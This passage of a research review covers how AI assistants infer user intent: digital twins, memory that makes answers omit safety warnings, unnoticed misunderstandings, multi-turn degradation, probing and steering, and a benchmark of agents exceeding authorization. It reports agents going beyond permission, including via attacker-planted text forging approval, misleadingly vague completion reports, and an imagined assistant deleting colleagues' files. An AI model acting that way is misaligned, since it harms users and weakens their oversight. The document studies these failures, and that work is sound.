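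A relative accuracy therefore means little unless we know what an uninformed guess would score. Park and colleagues report this baseline in a later version of their study, which uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Choosing the most common answer to each survey question was right 59.3% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so this guess already has a relative accuracy of about 75%. Twins built from demographic facts scored 60.4%, those built from interviews 69.4%, and those built from interviews and surveys together 72.8%. Interviews alone closed half of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, and interviews and surveys together closed two thirds of it. These twins reflected a good deal about individuals, though less than a figure like 85% suggests.

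The studies also calculated correlation differently. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question, whereas the 2024 study calculated it across questions for each person. The second kind of correlation can be high just because a twin predicts which statements most people agree with. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same difference when they tested other models on the Twin-2K-500 questions. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, while correlations across one person's answers were medium to large.

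Accuracy also depends on how closely the new questions relate to the record. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that the interviews had covered directly, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. In the mega-study, the participants' earlier answers were much less informative. Peng and colleagues checked this by training a conventional statistical model on up to 650 other people's answers to each new question. Even with everyone's full record, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The weak results are therefore partly due to what the 500 questions left out, which a better language model could not fix by itself.

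### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also examined how the twins' errors were distributed, and identified five distortions.

The first is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to imitate. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed from the model's by 0.175 on average and from its person's by 0.252.

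The twins were also prone to stereotyping. Their answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those of models given only the person's demographics. Two managers of the same age, income, religion and politics would tend to get similar twins, even if the managers' answers to the other questions had little in common.

Peng and colleagues call differences in accuracy between groups "representation bias". The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. An employer that tested its assistant on senior staff could therefore overestimate how well it models everyone else.

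The twins' answers were ideologically biased. Compared with the people they imitated, the twins more often answered that others are fair and trustworthy, and they expressed more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. Their answers were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and described targeted advertising as less intrusive. Averaging over many twins would not remove errors like these, because they lean the same way from one twin to the next.

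The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins' answers reflected knowledge that the people they modeled lacked, and avoided mistakes those people made. Toubia and colleagues had seen this too. They asked about a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins. In another experiment, participants saw a high or low number before estimating how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number influenced people's estimates, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54.

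Hyper-rationality makes a twin worse at prediction, but it could occasionally make an assistant more useful. A twin of the manager might keep the sales forecast warning that she always cuts by mistake, because the underlying model favours sensible choices in general, not because it had inferred that she wants the warning. The same tendency could lead it to overrule her when she has a good reason for a choice that looks irrational.

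Better data and newer models reduce some of these distortions, though Peng and colleagues, who mainly used GPT-4.1, got no better results overall from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. In the later version of their study, Park and colleagues found that twins built from both interviews and surveys agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic model 64% of the time. For twins built from demographics alone, the figures were 61% and 75%. The twins built from interviews and surveys also agreed with their person slightly more often than with a demographic stereotype. Because Park and colleagues asked mostly about social attitudes, their results don't show that the twins in the mega-study would have improved as much.

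Hyper-rationality did not improve. In the economic games, twins given interviews and surveys were no more accurate than twins given demographic facts, and guessing the average choice for everyone worked about as well. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

### Does a longer record help?

Giving a model more of the same kind of evidence about a person improves its predictions only slightly. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the full interviews with bullet-point summaries, it fell to 68.7%. They suggest that once a model has the relevant information about a person, further details don't change its predictions much. Adding a different kind of evidence helped more. Models given both interviews and surveys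 scored about three points higher than models given either alone.

Replacing the full Twin-2K-500 answers with a summary lowered performance by almost four points in Toubia and colleagues' study, but hardly at all in Peng and colleagues' mega-study. The mega-study's summary was a tenth as long as the full record and gave each person's personality scores and how they compared with other people's.

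Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had models fill in a personality questionnaire from a person's Facebook posts. Extra text sometimes improved the predictions, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made them worse. The models also did worse with unusual people. On a five-point scale of openness to experience, GPT-4 was off by about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users but by about 1.1 for the least open quarter. The study covered only 125 people, whose posts averaged fewer than 900 words, and used older models, so newer ones may do better.

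Choosing relevant evidence seems to matter more than collecting a lot of it. When Zhang and Ma predicted people's answers to a personality test, a selection of closely related information worked nearly as well as all the information they had.

In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) sorted each person's survey answers into three profiles, covering their background, how they make decisions and what they value. Compared with the raw transcript, the profiles raised accuracy by 1.27 percentage points on one small model and 1.19 on another. Most of the gain came from the values profile. Letting the model that wrote the profiles draw bolder inferences about the person had no significant effect. The study used 100 people, and the gains came largely from predicting purchases. When the researchers gave all 17 tasks equal weight, only one of the two overall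 gains remained statistically significant.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, gained more accuracy by building a profile for a single task, predicting whether someone would buy a product. Their program tried different kinds of evidence on 20 people and 20 products, then selected seven survey questions about how well people control their spending and how much they like distinctive brands. They tested this short profile on 30 new people and 20 new products. It raised accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% when predictions were scored against people's answers from one session, and from 55.8% to 62.6% against their answers from another. Larger models that read the full transcript were not significantly more accurate.

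Even so, a coin toss would be right half the time, and the participants gave the same answer in both sessions 85% of the time. The method also needs other people's answers to the same kind of question to identify what is relevant. For example, other people's purchases can show that spending habits matter when someone chooses juice. The assistant has no comparable data on what managers mean when they ask it to tidy a folder.

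### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

A twin could predict a person's answers as accurately as her own repeated answers do and still give an assistant little information about what she intends. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't settle a person's intent. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that many algorithms predict behaviour without inferring the mental state behind it. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers hope to identify preferences. An algorithm that automates a radiologist's work predicts the diagnoses she makes in the moment, but a hospital would rather have her considered judgement. The paper attributes these differences to people clicking without thinking, and to experts getting tired and making systematic errors.

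One of its examples is a "smart" pantry that watches what its owner eats, learns her preferences and keeps her kitchen stocked. Suppose she eats crisps whenever they are in the house and wishes she didn't. The pantry could correctly predict that she will finish every bag, and so keep ordering more. Each bag she eats would make its next prediction more confident, even though she would have left crisps off the shopping list if she had written it herself.

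*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, presents a mathematical model of an online media platform that tries to serve its users but can observe only how much they use it. What users do in the moment may be inconsistent with what they want. In the model, users can have long sessions that give them very little value, and changes to the platform can raise usage steadily until users suddenly quit the platform.

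A platform can increase usage while making its users worse off. Suppose a viewer impulsively continues to the next video nine times in ten, so her average session is ten videos. Each video is worth one unit to her, but she would have got two units from spending that time on something else, so she loses ten units per session. If the platform makes its videos more tempting, so that she continues nineteen times in twenty, her average session doubles to twenty videos and her loss doubles too. A platform that measured only viewing would count this as a success. If each video were worth three units to her, however, the longer session would double her gain instead. Kleinberg and his co-authors similarly find that making content more engaging can leave users happier or less happy, depending on how the content changes.

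Habits cause a milder version of the problem. The manager might keep cutting the third paragraph of her weekly report for weeks after the director who disliked long reports had left. A twin trained on her edits would predict those cuts correctly, even though she no longer had a reason to make them.

Preferences also change, so a long record mixes old ones with new. Zhang and Ma studied whether twins adjust to the time they are asked about, using surveys from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. The models usually recognised the dates and events in their instructions, but this made little difference to how well they predicted people's answers. One model's accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% whatever the researchers told it about the date or current events. The study didn't measure how quickly preferences go out of date, but it suggests that telling an assistant today's date would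 not be enough to make it discount what it learned about the manager last year.

### "Prefers short, simple answers"

An accurate memory of a person's preference can still lead an assistant to act against her intent. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) used 100 everyday questions about matters such as health, money, law and safety to test what happens when an assistant remembers that its user likes brief answers. In each case, the assistant's memory also held facts about the user that created a risk she didn't mention. For example, a user with an attached garage might ask where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. She needs to know about carbon monoxide, even though she hasn't asked.

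Cahyono then added one line to the memory, "Prefers short, simple answers", and counted how many answers left out at least one critical item.

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

With the line in memory, between 78% and 96% of the answers with a critical omission gave no sign that anything was missing. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so the user has nothing to check. Brevity didn't make the omissions unavoidable. In the generator case, the Gemini model gave a 23-word answer that included the warning to keep the generator at a distance.

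The same line also led models to make choices for the user that depended on the user's values. Twenty of the questions, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance, had no single right answer. Without the line, models made the choice and left out the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. With it, the rate ranged from 3% for GPT-6 Luna to 38% for Gemini.

An assistant may also write notes the user didn't ask for. In another test, users mentioned during an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Most models almost always recorded this as a general trait, and four of the five then left out critical information more often when answering questions on other subjects. Cahyono found that part of this effect came from having any earlier chat in memory. Text on a web page can also cause some models to save a false preference as the user's own.

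Language models wrote the scenarios, and one person reviewed them. Two models graded the answers. They agreed on 82% of the critical items, and an omission counted only if both found it. Cahyono chose situations in which a short answer could be dangerous, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The comparison between the two columns is stronger evidence, because only one line of memory differed.

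That line describes what the user generally likes, but when she asks about the generator, she also wants to avoid poisoning her family. The manager's preference for short reports could cause a similar problem. If the assistant has stored it as a preference for short answers, it may reply "Done, archived" and leave out the ninety-day limit because it expects her to find that detail tedious.

Cahyono tried two remedies in a harder test, where the memory described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user also asked the assistant to keep it simple. The first was an instruction never to leave out information that could change the user's decision, and to say so if any details were missing. Silent omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers, but mostly because the models now told the user that something was missing. Gemini, for example, still omitted critical information in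 58% of its answers, compared with 68% before.

In the other remedy, the model first listed what the user must know, without seeing her profile, and then used the profile to write an answer that suited her. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than the instruction did. The manager's assistant could likewise first note that the server erases files after ninety days, then tell her so as briefly as she likes.

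## Why do misunderstandings in human-AI conversations go unnoticed?

Suppose the assistant moves the forty old drafts to the company's archive server, which will erase them in ninety days, and writes, "Done, archived". The manager thinks they are in a subfolder and replies "thanks". She takes the assistant's message as confirmation, and the assistant takes her thanks as approval, so neither has any sign of the misunderstanding.

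Two people could misunderstand each other in the same way, but they catch many such mistakes early through conversational habits. Some of those habits stop working when one speaker is an AI system.

### How people check that they have understood

In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described understanding as something people establish together while they talk, through a process they called grounding. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises the process. One person presents something, such as an instruction, and the other gives some evidence of having understood it. When the evidence is good enough for their purpose, both accept what was presented as part of their common ground and carry on. If it isn't, the listener can ask for clarification ("which folder?"), and the speaker can repair the misunderstanding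 ("no, last year's").

People also try to keep their combined effort low. Perfecting a message often takes more work than starting with a rough one and fixing it if it fails, so speakers start with a short description, or give a long one in parts and check that the listener follows. "Clean this up before Friday" is a sensible message if the assistant asks about anything it can't work out. If the assistant guesses instead, the manager is relying on a check that never happens.

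People can accept slight evidence that they have been understood, such as an "ok", a relevant next remark, or the other person simply moving on. Poelitz and colleagues summarize an experiment by Monk in which people worked on the layout of a bank. Monk suggested that, without a shared workspace, they made sure they agreed on solutions but treated the arguments for them, which they cared less about, as accepted unless someone clearly objected. This is efficient when listeners speak up if they don't understand, but it fails when they don't know they have misunderstood.

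Text chat removes some of the evidence of a misunderstanding, such as a hesitant "uh-huh", although people can reread what the other wrote. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) cites research in which people stopped to clear up a misunderstanding roughly once every 1.4 minutes of conversation, and did so in similar ways across unrelated languages. Abbaschian also cites a study that found people are less likely to do this when they know they are talking to an artificial agent.

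Abbaschian separates the processes that generate a misunderstanding from those that amplify it and those that determine whether anyone detects it. In the manager's case, the two senses of "archive" generated the misunderstanding. If she now tells her team that the old drafts are safe and they delete their own copies, they will have amplified it. Nobody has detected the misunderstanding because "Done, archived" fits both senses. Abbaschian argues that AI systems have mainly changed how many misunderstandings people detect, not how many arise. That is a plausible reading of research from nine fields, but the review doesn't measure either rate.

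### Twenty-four puzzle pieces

Poelitz and colleagues studied grounding between people and AI systems by adapting a puzzle that psychologists had used with pairs of people. A Helper sees a target pattern made of four pieces. A Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, but can't see the target. In a text chat, the Helper describes each piece and where it goes, and the Worker places it.

Forty people each played with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. In half the pairs, the Helper also received snapshots of the Worker's board. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same pieces in new arrangements, so they could agree on short names for the pieces.

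In earlier studies, pairs of people who couldn't see each other's work made up for it by talking more, with more confirmations, more detailed descriptions and more questions. The pairs with GPT-4.1 didn't compensate this way when the board was hidden, using about as many words but solving significantly fewer puzzles correctly. In the pairs with a human Helper, the AI Worker asked for clarification less often when the board was hidden, and the Helper made fewer repairs. In most messages, the sender just accepted the previous message and moved on. The pairs didn't become more accurate with practice in either condition.

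People may have stopped checking for misunderstandings because checking didn't help. In the chat logs, one participant, playing the Worker, asked "is that right?" and GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board, then gave the next instruction. It often failed to clarify when asked, or kept its old assumption after a correction. Some participants also adopted the piece numbers that GPT-4.1 used in its messages ("put ID0 on 0,0"), which left less to interpret.

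The study was small, tested only one model, and used older experiments for its comparison with pairs of people, not a control group playing the same game. But the result conflicts with what grounding theory predicts, because both sides checked less when they needed to check more.

### Confident about the wrong piece

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the same three researchers asked whether the AI Worker had any sign that it might be wrong. They used recorded turns in which a person told GPT-4.1 which piece to place, and marked by hand the piece the person meant. GPT-4.1 got 53% of the 554 placements right.

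A language model assigns a probability to each bit of text it might produce next, including the number of the puzzle piece it picks. For the pieces GPT-4.1 placed, these probabilities averaged 0.97, far above its real success rate. When the researchers asked it in a separate request to divide probability among all 24 pieces, it gave the pieces it had placed an average of 0.55, which was close to that rate.

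That makes the second estimate well calibrated on average, but it was not much better than the inflated probabilities at identifying which placements were wrong. Given one right and one wrong placement chosen at random, the second estimate would assign more confidence to the right one about 65% of the time, compared with 64% for the inflated probabilities and 50% for a coin toss.

The researchers also replayed single turns with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 while varying how specific the instruction was. The most specific version gave the piece's number, colour, pattern and position, and the vaguest was "Place the next piece." The error rate rose from 0% with the most specific version to 77% with the vaguest. This is unsurprising, because nobody could reliably follow the vaguest instruction. The models' responses did reflect the problem. Their stated uncertainty rose as the instructions became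 vaguer, and the two newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, more often placed no piece.

The models were much worse at detecting ambiguity caused by similar-looking pieces. When the researchers kept the instruction fixed, for example "place the spiral piece", and added five lookalikes to the table, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. A model's first choice often switched to one of the lookalikes with almost the same confidence as before, whereas a model that detected the ambiguity would have divided its confidence among the similar pieces.

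This is a bad combination for the Helper, who can't see the other pieces and so can't know that "the spiral piece" fits six of them. Only the Worker can notice the ambiguity. Similarly, if the manager asks for "the client report" and the folder contains two, she may have forgotten the second one, and she depends on the assistant to mention it.

The models seldom asked for clarification. Given the original human instructions, GPT-4.1 asked in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-5 in 16.7%. When the pieces were described in text instead of shown in pictures, GPT-5's rate rose to 23.8%. In the picture version, GPT-5 asked twice as often in turns where the original Worker had chosen the wrong piece (22%) as in turns where the Worker had chosen the right one (11%). In the text version, the difference was too small to be reliable. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 but asked less often, so newer models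 don't necessarily ask more.

### What people accepted

The Worker's silence would matter less if Helpers could spot the errors. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded exchanges to 210 people and asked them to act as the Helper. For each placement, participants judged how likely it was to be right and chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

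Participants were divided at random into five groups, which received different information about the same placements.

| What participants received | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece it had placed | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed on moves the researchers knew were wrong | 74% | 36% |
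| The same, with doubt expressed when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

When people saw only the original messages, they accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Those messages frequently repeated the Helper's words. If the Helper asks for "the pink piece" and the AI reports that it has placed the pink piece, the report is true whichever pink piece it picked. Likewise, "Done, archived" is true whatever the AI archived.

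A precise description lets the Helper compare what she wanted with what she got. It reduced acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 percentage points and left acceptance of right moves unchanged. Participants rated the AI's apparent confidence at about 86 out of 100 either way. The manager would have benefited from a similarly precise message, such as "I moved the forty drafts to the archive server, which erases files after ninety days."

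Expressions of doubt, or hedges, helped further when the researchers put them on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People who read these messages did about as well as those who could see the board. But a working assistant can't place hedges this way, because it would have to already know which of its moves were wrong.

In the realistic version, the hedge appeared whenever the model's stated uncertainty passed a fixed threshold. This flagged 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. On these exchanges, the model's confidence in its choice was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones.

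The hedges still influenced people. Acceptance of the 13 right moves that carried a hedge fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because a message with no hedge now seemed more trustworthy. The researchers didn't test either change separately, so both are only suggestive.

At the rates in the table, people who received only descriptions would accept about 28 of 36 right moves and 37 of 64 wrong ones. With hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, they would accept about 22 right moves and 32 wrong ones, which is about five fewer mistakes but also about six fewer good moves. The hedges therefore brought no clear benefit. Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good, but the evidence for harm is weak, because the two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they told right moves from wrong.

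Participants in this study judged recordings, and their choices did not affect the puzzle. People whose own files were at stake might check more carefully, but they might also be busier.

### When an instruction arrives in pieces

An early mistake in a long conversation can spoil what comes later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse language models do when they receive an instruction bit by bit.

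They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into small pieces. The tasks included writing code, querying databases, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents. In one arithmetic problem, the solver must work out how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his hourly rate, then the target of 60, and finally the melting.

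A second language model played the user. It revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, splitting the instructions across several messages lowered average performance by 39%. When the models received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces did not explain the drop. In the two models tested with gradually finer splits, performance fell even when the instructions were split across only two messages.

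The models became somewhat less capable of the tasks and much less consistent. Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times per model and compared good runs with bad ones. Scores in the good runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. A user who had the same conversation twice could therefore get a correct answer the first time and a useless one the second.

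Laban and Hayashi traced part of the problem to models answering too early. For example, a model told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60 may answer three hours. If it is then told that 8 snowballs melt each hour, it should start again, because Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. But models tended to build on their earlier attempts, including assumptions that the user had never stated. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between.

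Repeating the user's information helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 with the split one. It scored 65.3 when the user restated everything so far in each message, and 76.6 when the user restated everything once at the end, but a real user rarely knows which message will be the last.

Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The losses varied widely by model and task, and a model that did better with complete instructions didn't necessarily hold up better when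 the instructions were split. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found similar losses on questions that take several steps to answer, even when the model could look up documents.

### Did the models fail, or did the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this explanation. They argue that splitting an instruction across turns harms a model's ability to infer what the user wants, but not its ability to do the task. In their account, models misread the user because they fill gaps with what an average user would want. The simulated user makes this worse by never objecting to a wrong assumption. It just supplies the next detail, which the model may treat as a sign that its earlier answer was acceptable.

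One remedy is to put a second language model between the user and the assistant. This second model reads the conversation so far and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. It follows a short list of rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with the original instructions. One rule was to gather every detail the user had given and ignore the assistant's replies.

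On four of the original six tasks, GPT-5.2's average score was above 90 with complete instructions and 48.5 with split ones. Rewriting raised it to 72.6, recovering over half of the loss. The other two models tested recovered about three fifths. A tool that stored and retrieved facts about the user raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, whereas rewriting raised it to 73.9, so remembering the details was evidently not the main difficulty.

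Liu and colleagues go further and claim that larger models or better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to infer the user's intent. That is true when a manager never mentions which folder she means, but not in this test, where the user reveals every detail if the conversation runs to its end. The same details in a single message are nearly always enough. The rewriting model did much better with only that conversation and some general rules, so the assistants had the information but failed to put it together.

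Training can improve how models perform when a task is split across several turns of a conversation. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li (2026) rewarded models for solving problems and for not answering when they had too little information. Performance in these conversations rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

A model's own earlier replies sometimes mislead it, so the rule about ignoring the assistant's replies may explain part of the gain from rewriting. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had it rewrite its final answer. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale. They then picked 237 conversations in which splitting had clearly done harm and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure probably overstates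 how much replacement helps, because the researchers chose failures and tried about six replacements in each, so a few would have improved by luck.

Whichever side of the dispute about causes is right, an overseer faces the same problem. The assistant settles on a wrong idea of what she wants and keeps working from it, and she can correct it only if she notices the misunderstanding.

### Would real users have spoken up?

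If simulated users never correct errors, the 39% may be too high for conversations with real people. *PersonaForge* (2026) found that users explicitly pointed out an error in 38.7% of real multi-turn conversations with AI agents. Their most common complaint, by a wide margin, was that the agent had lost track of the context. Such corrections would probably have prevented some of the failures in the simulation.

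Laban and Hayashi expect the bias to run the other way. They acknowledge that their conversations don't represent real ones, but point out that their simulated users always supply enough information eventually and stay on topic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared simulated and real customers in customer-service tasks, gives them some support. AI agents succeeded with 63.6% of the real customers and up to 77.8% of the simulated ones, who volunteered information and were patient with the agent's mistakes. However, the simulated users in the split-instruction test held information back, so they may not have made the task easier in the same way.

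Researchers disagree about how far to trust simulated users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that they can be an effective and cheap substitute for people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that conversations with real and simulated users tend to fail for different reasons. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) raises the possibility that a simulator could object as often as people do overall, yet not object more when the assistant gives it more reason to.

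Evidence from real questions would avoid the problem. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' medical questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the next. But follow-up questions may be harder, and nobody had split a single request into parts, so the drop supports the simulated result only indirectly.

The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how much real users lose, and the evidence doesn't establish whether it is too high or too low. That probably depends on whether the user can see the mistake. A programmer who runs faulty code gets an error message and complains. In the puzzle study, people who could see the board accepted 30% of the wrong moves, while people who had only the AI's message accepted 78%. The manager is much closer to the second group, because she can see the message "Done, archived" but not the server.

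## Does a system that has understood a request act on that understanding?

Suppose the manager finds on Wednesday that the assistant has deleted six of her colleagues' files from the shared folder, along with her own old drafts. The assistant may have misunderstood her by taking "this" to mean everything in the folder, and she will probably conclude that it did. But a system can also understand what someone wants and then do something else.

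The deletion has three possible explanations. The assistant may have misread her intent. It may have read her correctly but acted out of habit (a lapse), such as removing anything that looks like a duplicate whenever it tidies a folder. Or it may have taken into account that she wouldn't want her colleagues' files deleted, but put something else first, such as finishing the job (an override). The files are gone in each case, but the remedies differ. Telling the assistant more about what she wants should prevent a misreading, and a well-timed reminder may prevent a lapse, but neither is likely to do much about an override.

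The simplest way for the manager to check for a misreading is to ask the assistant, before it does anything, whose files it may delete. If it answers "everyone's", it has misread her. If it answers "only yours" and then deletes other people's, it was at least able to interpret her request correctly, though her question may have prompted an inference that it wouldn't have made while working. Researchers with access to the assistant's internals can check more directly whether it represented her intent when it acted.

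Neither test separates a lapse from an override, because neither shows whether the limit played any part in the decision. One way to find out is to read the reasoning that many models write before they act, where a model may mention the limit and then dismiss it. Another is to remove the competing goal. If the assistant deletes colleagues' files only when the folder is too full to save the new report, pressure to finish is a better explanation than habit.

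### Praise or criticism

People who share something they have made may want recognition or criticism. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether language models represent which one a person wants, and whether the models' replies reflect it.

Each message ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before them differed. In one version the sender was proud of the work and rarely shared any, and in the other they asked for blunt criticism. Kwon used 60 objects and eight wordings of each wish.

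Kwon then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell the two wishes apart just before the model began its reply. Both versions ended with the same words, so any difference in activity at that point had to come from the earlier sentence. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on the eighth, so that it could not rely on particular phrases. The probe was right every time on all six models, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than guessing.

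Only the senders who wanted criticism had made an explicit request, so the probe might have been detecting requests in general. Kwon checked this by having the other senders explicitly ask for celebration. The probe was still right about 90% to 100% of the time on the four models tested, compared with 69% for counting words.

The replies were much less reliable. Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it acknowledged the work without offering feedback. Three human raters marked 60 replies without knowing the program's scores, and their marks broadly agreed with those scores.

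| Model | Honoured the wish by default | Honoured it with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Llama-3.1-8B and the two smaller Qwen models often offered feedback to people who hadn't asked for any, even though the probe detected that those people wanted recognition. The other three models mostly respected that wish. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Mistral-7B did better than a Qwen model twice as large.

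Steering means adding a fixed pattern to a network's activity while it generates text. Kwon used the pattern that best distinguished a wish for recognition from a wish for criticism, adding it at a layer where it proved effective. This raised the three low scores well beyond what chance could explain, but the gains for the other three models were too small to be clear. Kwon also tried 48 random patterns of the same strength on each of the two smaller Qwen models. None matched the effect of the real pattern, though the best came close.

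Steering restored the right behaviour for people who wanted recognition, but it also pushed the models towards treating everyone as if they wanted it. When Kwon applied the same pattern to messages that asked for blunt criticism, the share of replies giving feedback fell from 77% to 7% on one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% on the other, and from 68% to 42% on Llama-3.1-8B.

Telling the model explicitly what the sender wanted gives better evidence of a lapse. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 65% to 93%, statistically no different from its score with steering. The sender had already made that wish clear, so the model had been given the information but hadn't used it. A vague reminder to consider what the person was looking for lowered the score to 45%, perhaps because it encouraged the model to help.

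A probe can pick up information that a network stores but never uses, so a perfect score doesn't by itself show that the model understood the sender. The model might only have kept a trace of the words. Kwon therefore also tested messages that implied a wish without stating it, such as a mention that the object was a birthday present for the sender's mother or was going into a portfolio. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for counting words. On another implied contrast, between wanting support and wanting help with a problem, the probe was right 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 57% for counting words. But the models' replies reflected this second contrast only weakly, and steering worked no better than random patterns. The case that a model understood a request but didn't act on it is therefore strongest when the sender says what they want.

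All six models are small and several generations old, and nobody outside the companies that run the leading models can probe them this way. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model Kwon probed, honoured the wish 78% of the time without steering. Honouring the wish isn't always right, because someone proud of a home-made generator shelter still needs to hear about carbon monoxide.

### One run in five

Unwanted feedback on a birdhouse does little harm, but an agent that can send messages, spend money or delete files can do much more harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents go beyond what their users have permitted.

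The researchers began with 44 documented cases collected from social media and forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They kept a case only if a well-meaning user had given an agent a task in ordinary language and an outside source supported the view that the agent had gone too far. For each case, they wrote down the instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would exceed the user's authorization. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but the user hasn't authorized it to post there from her account. The researchers then expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

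They sorted the pressures into 14 types, five of which come from the user's instructions or settings. For example, an instruction may be vague about where to stop, a phrase may have two plausible meanings, or an old instruction may look as though it still applies. The other nine come from the agent's surroundings. The permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, an urgent item may sit next to the ones the agent should handle, or someone without authority may insist that an extra step is reasonable. Two of these nine are attacks, in which an attacker plants text to order the agent to overstep or to forge the user's approval.

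The test environment did not block the forbidden actions, and the agent could finish every task without them. A language model played the user. It replied only when the agent contacted it, and refused any request that went beyond the original permission.

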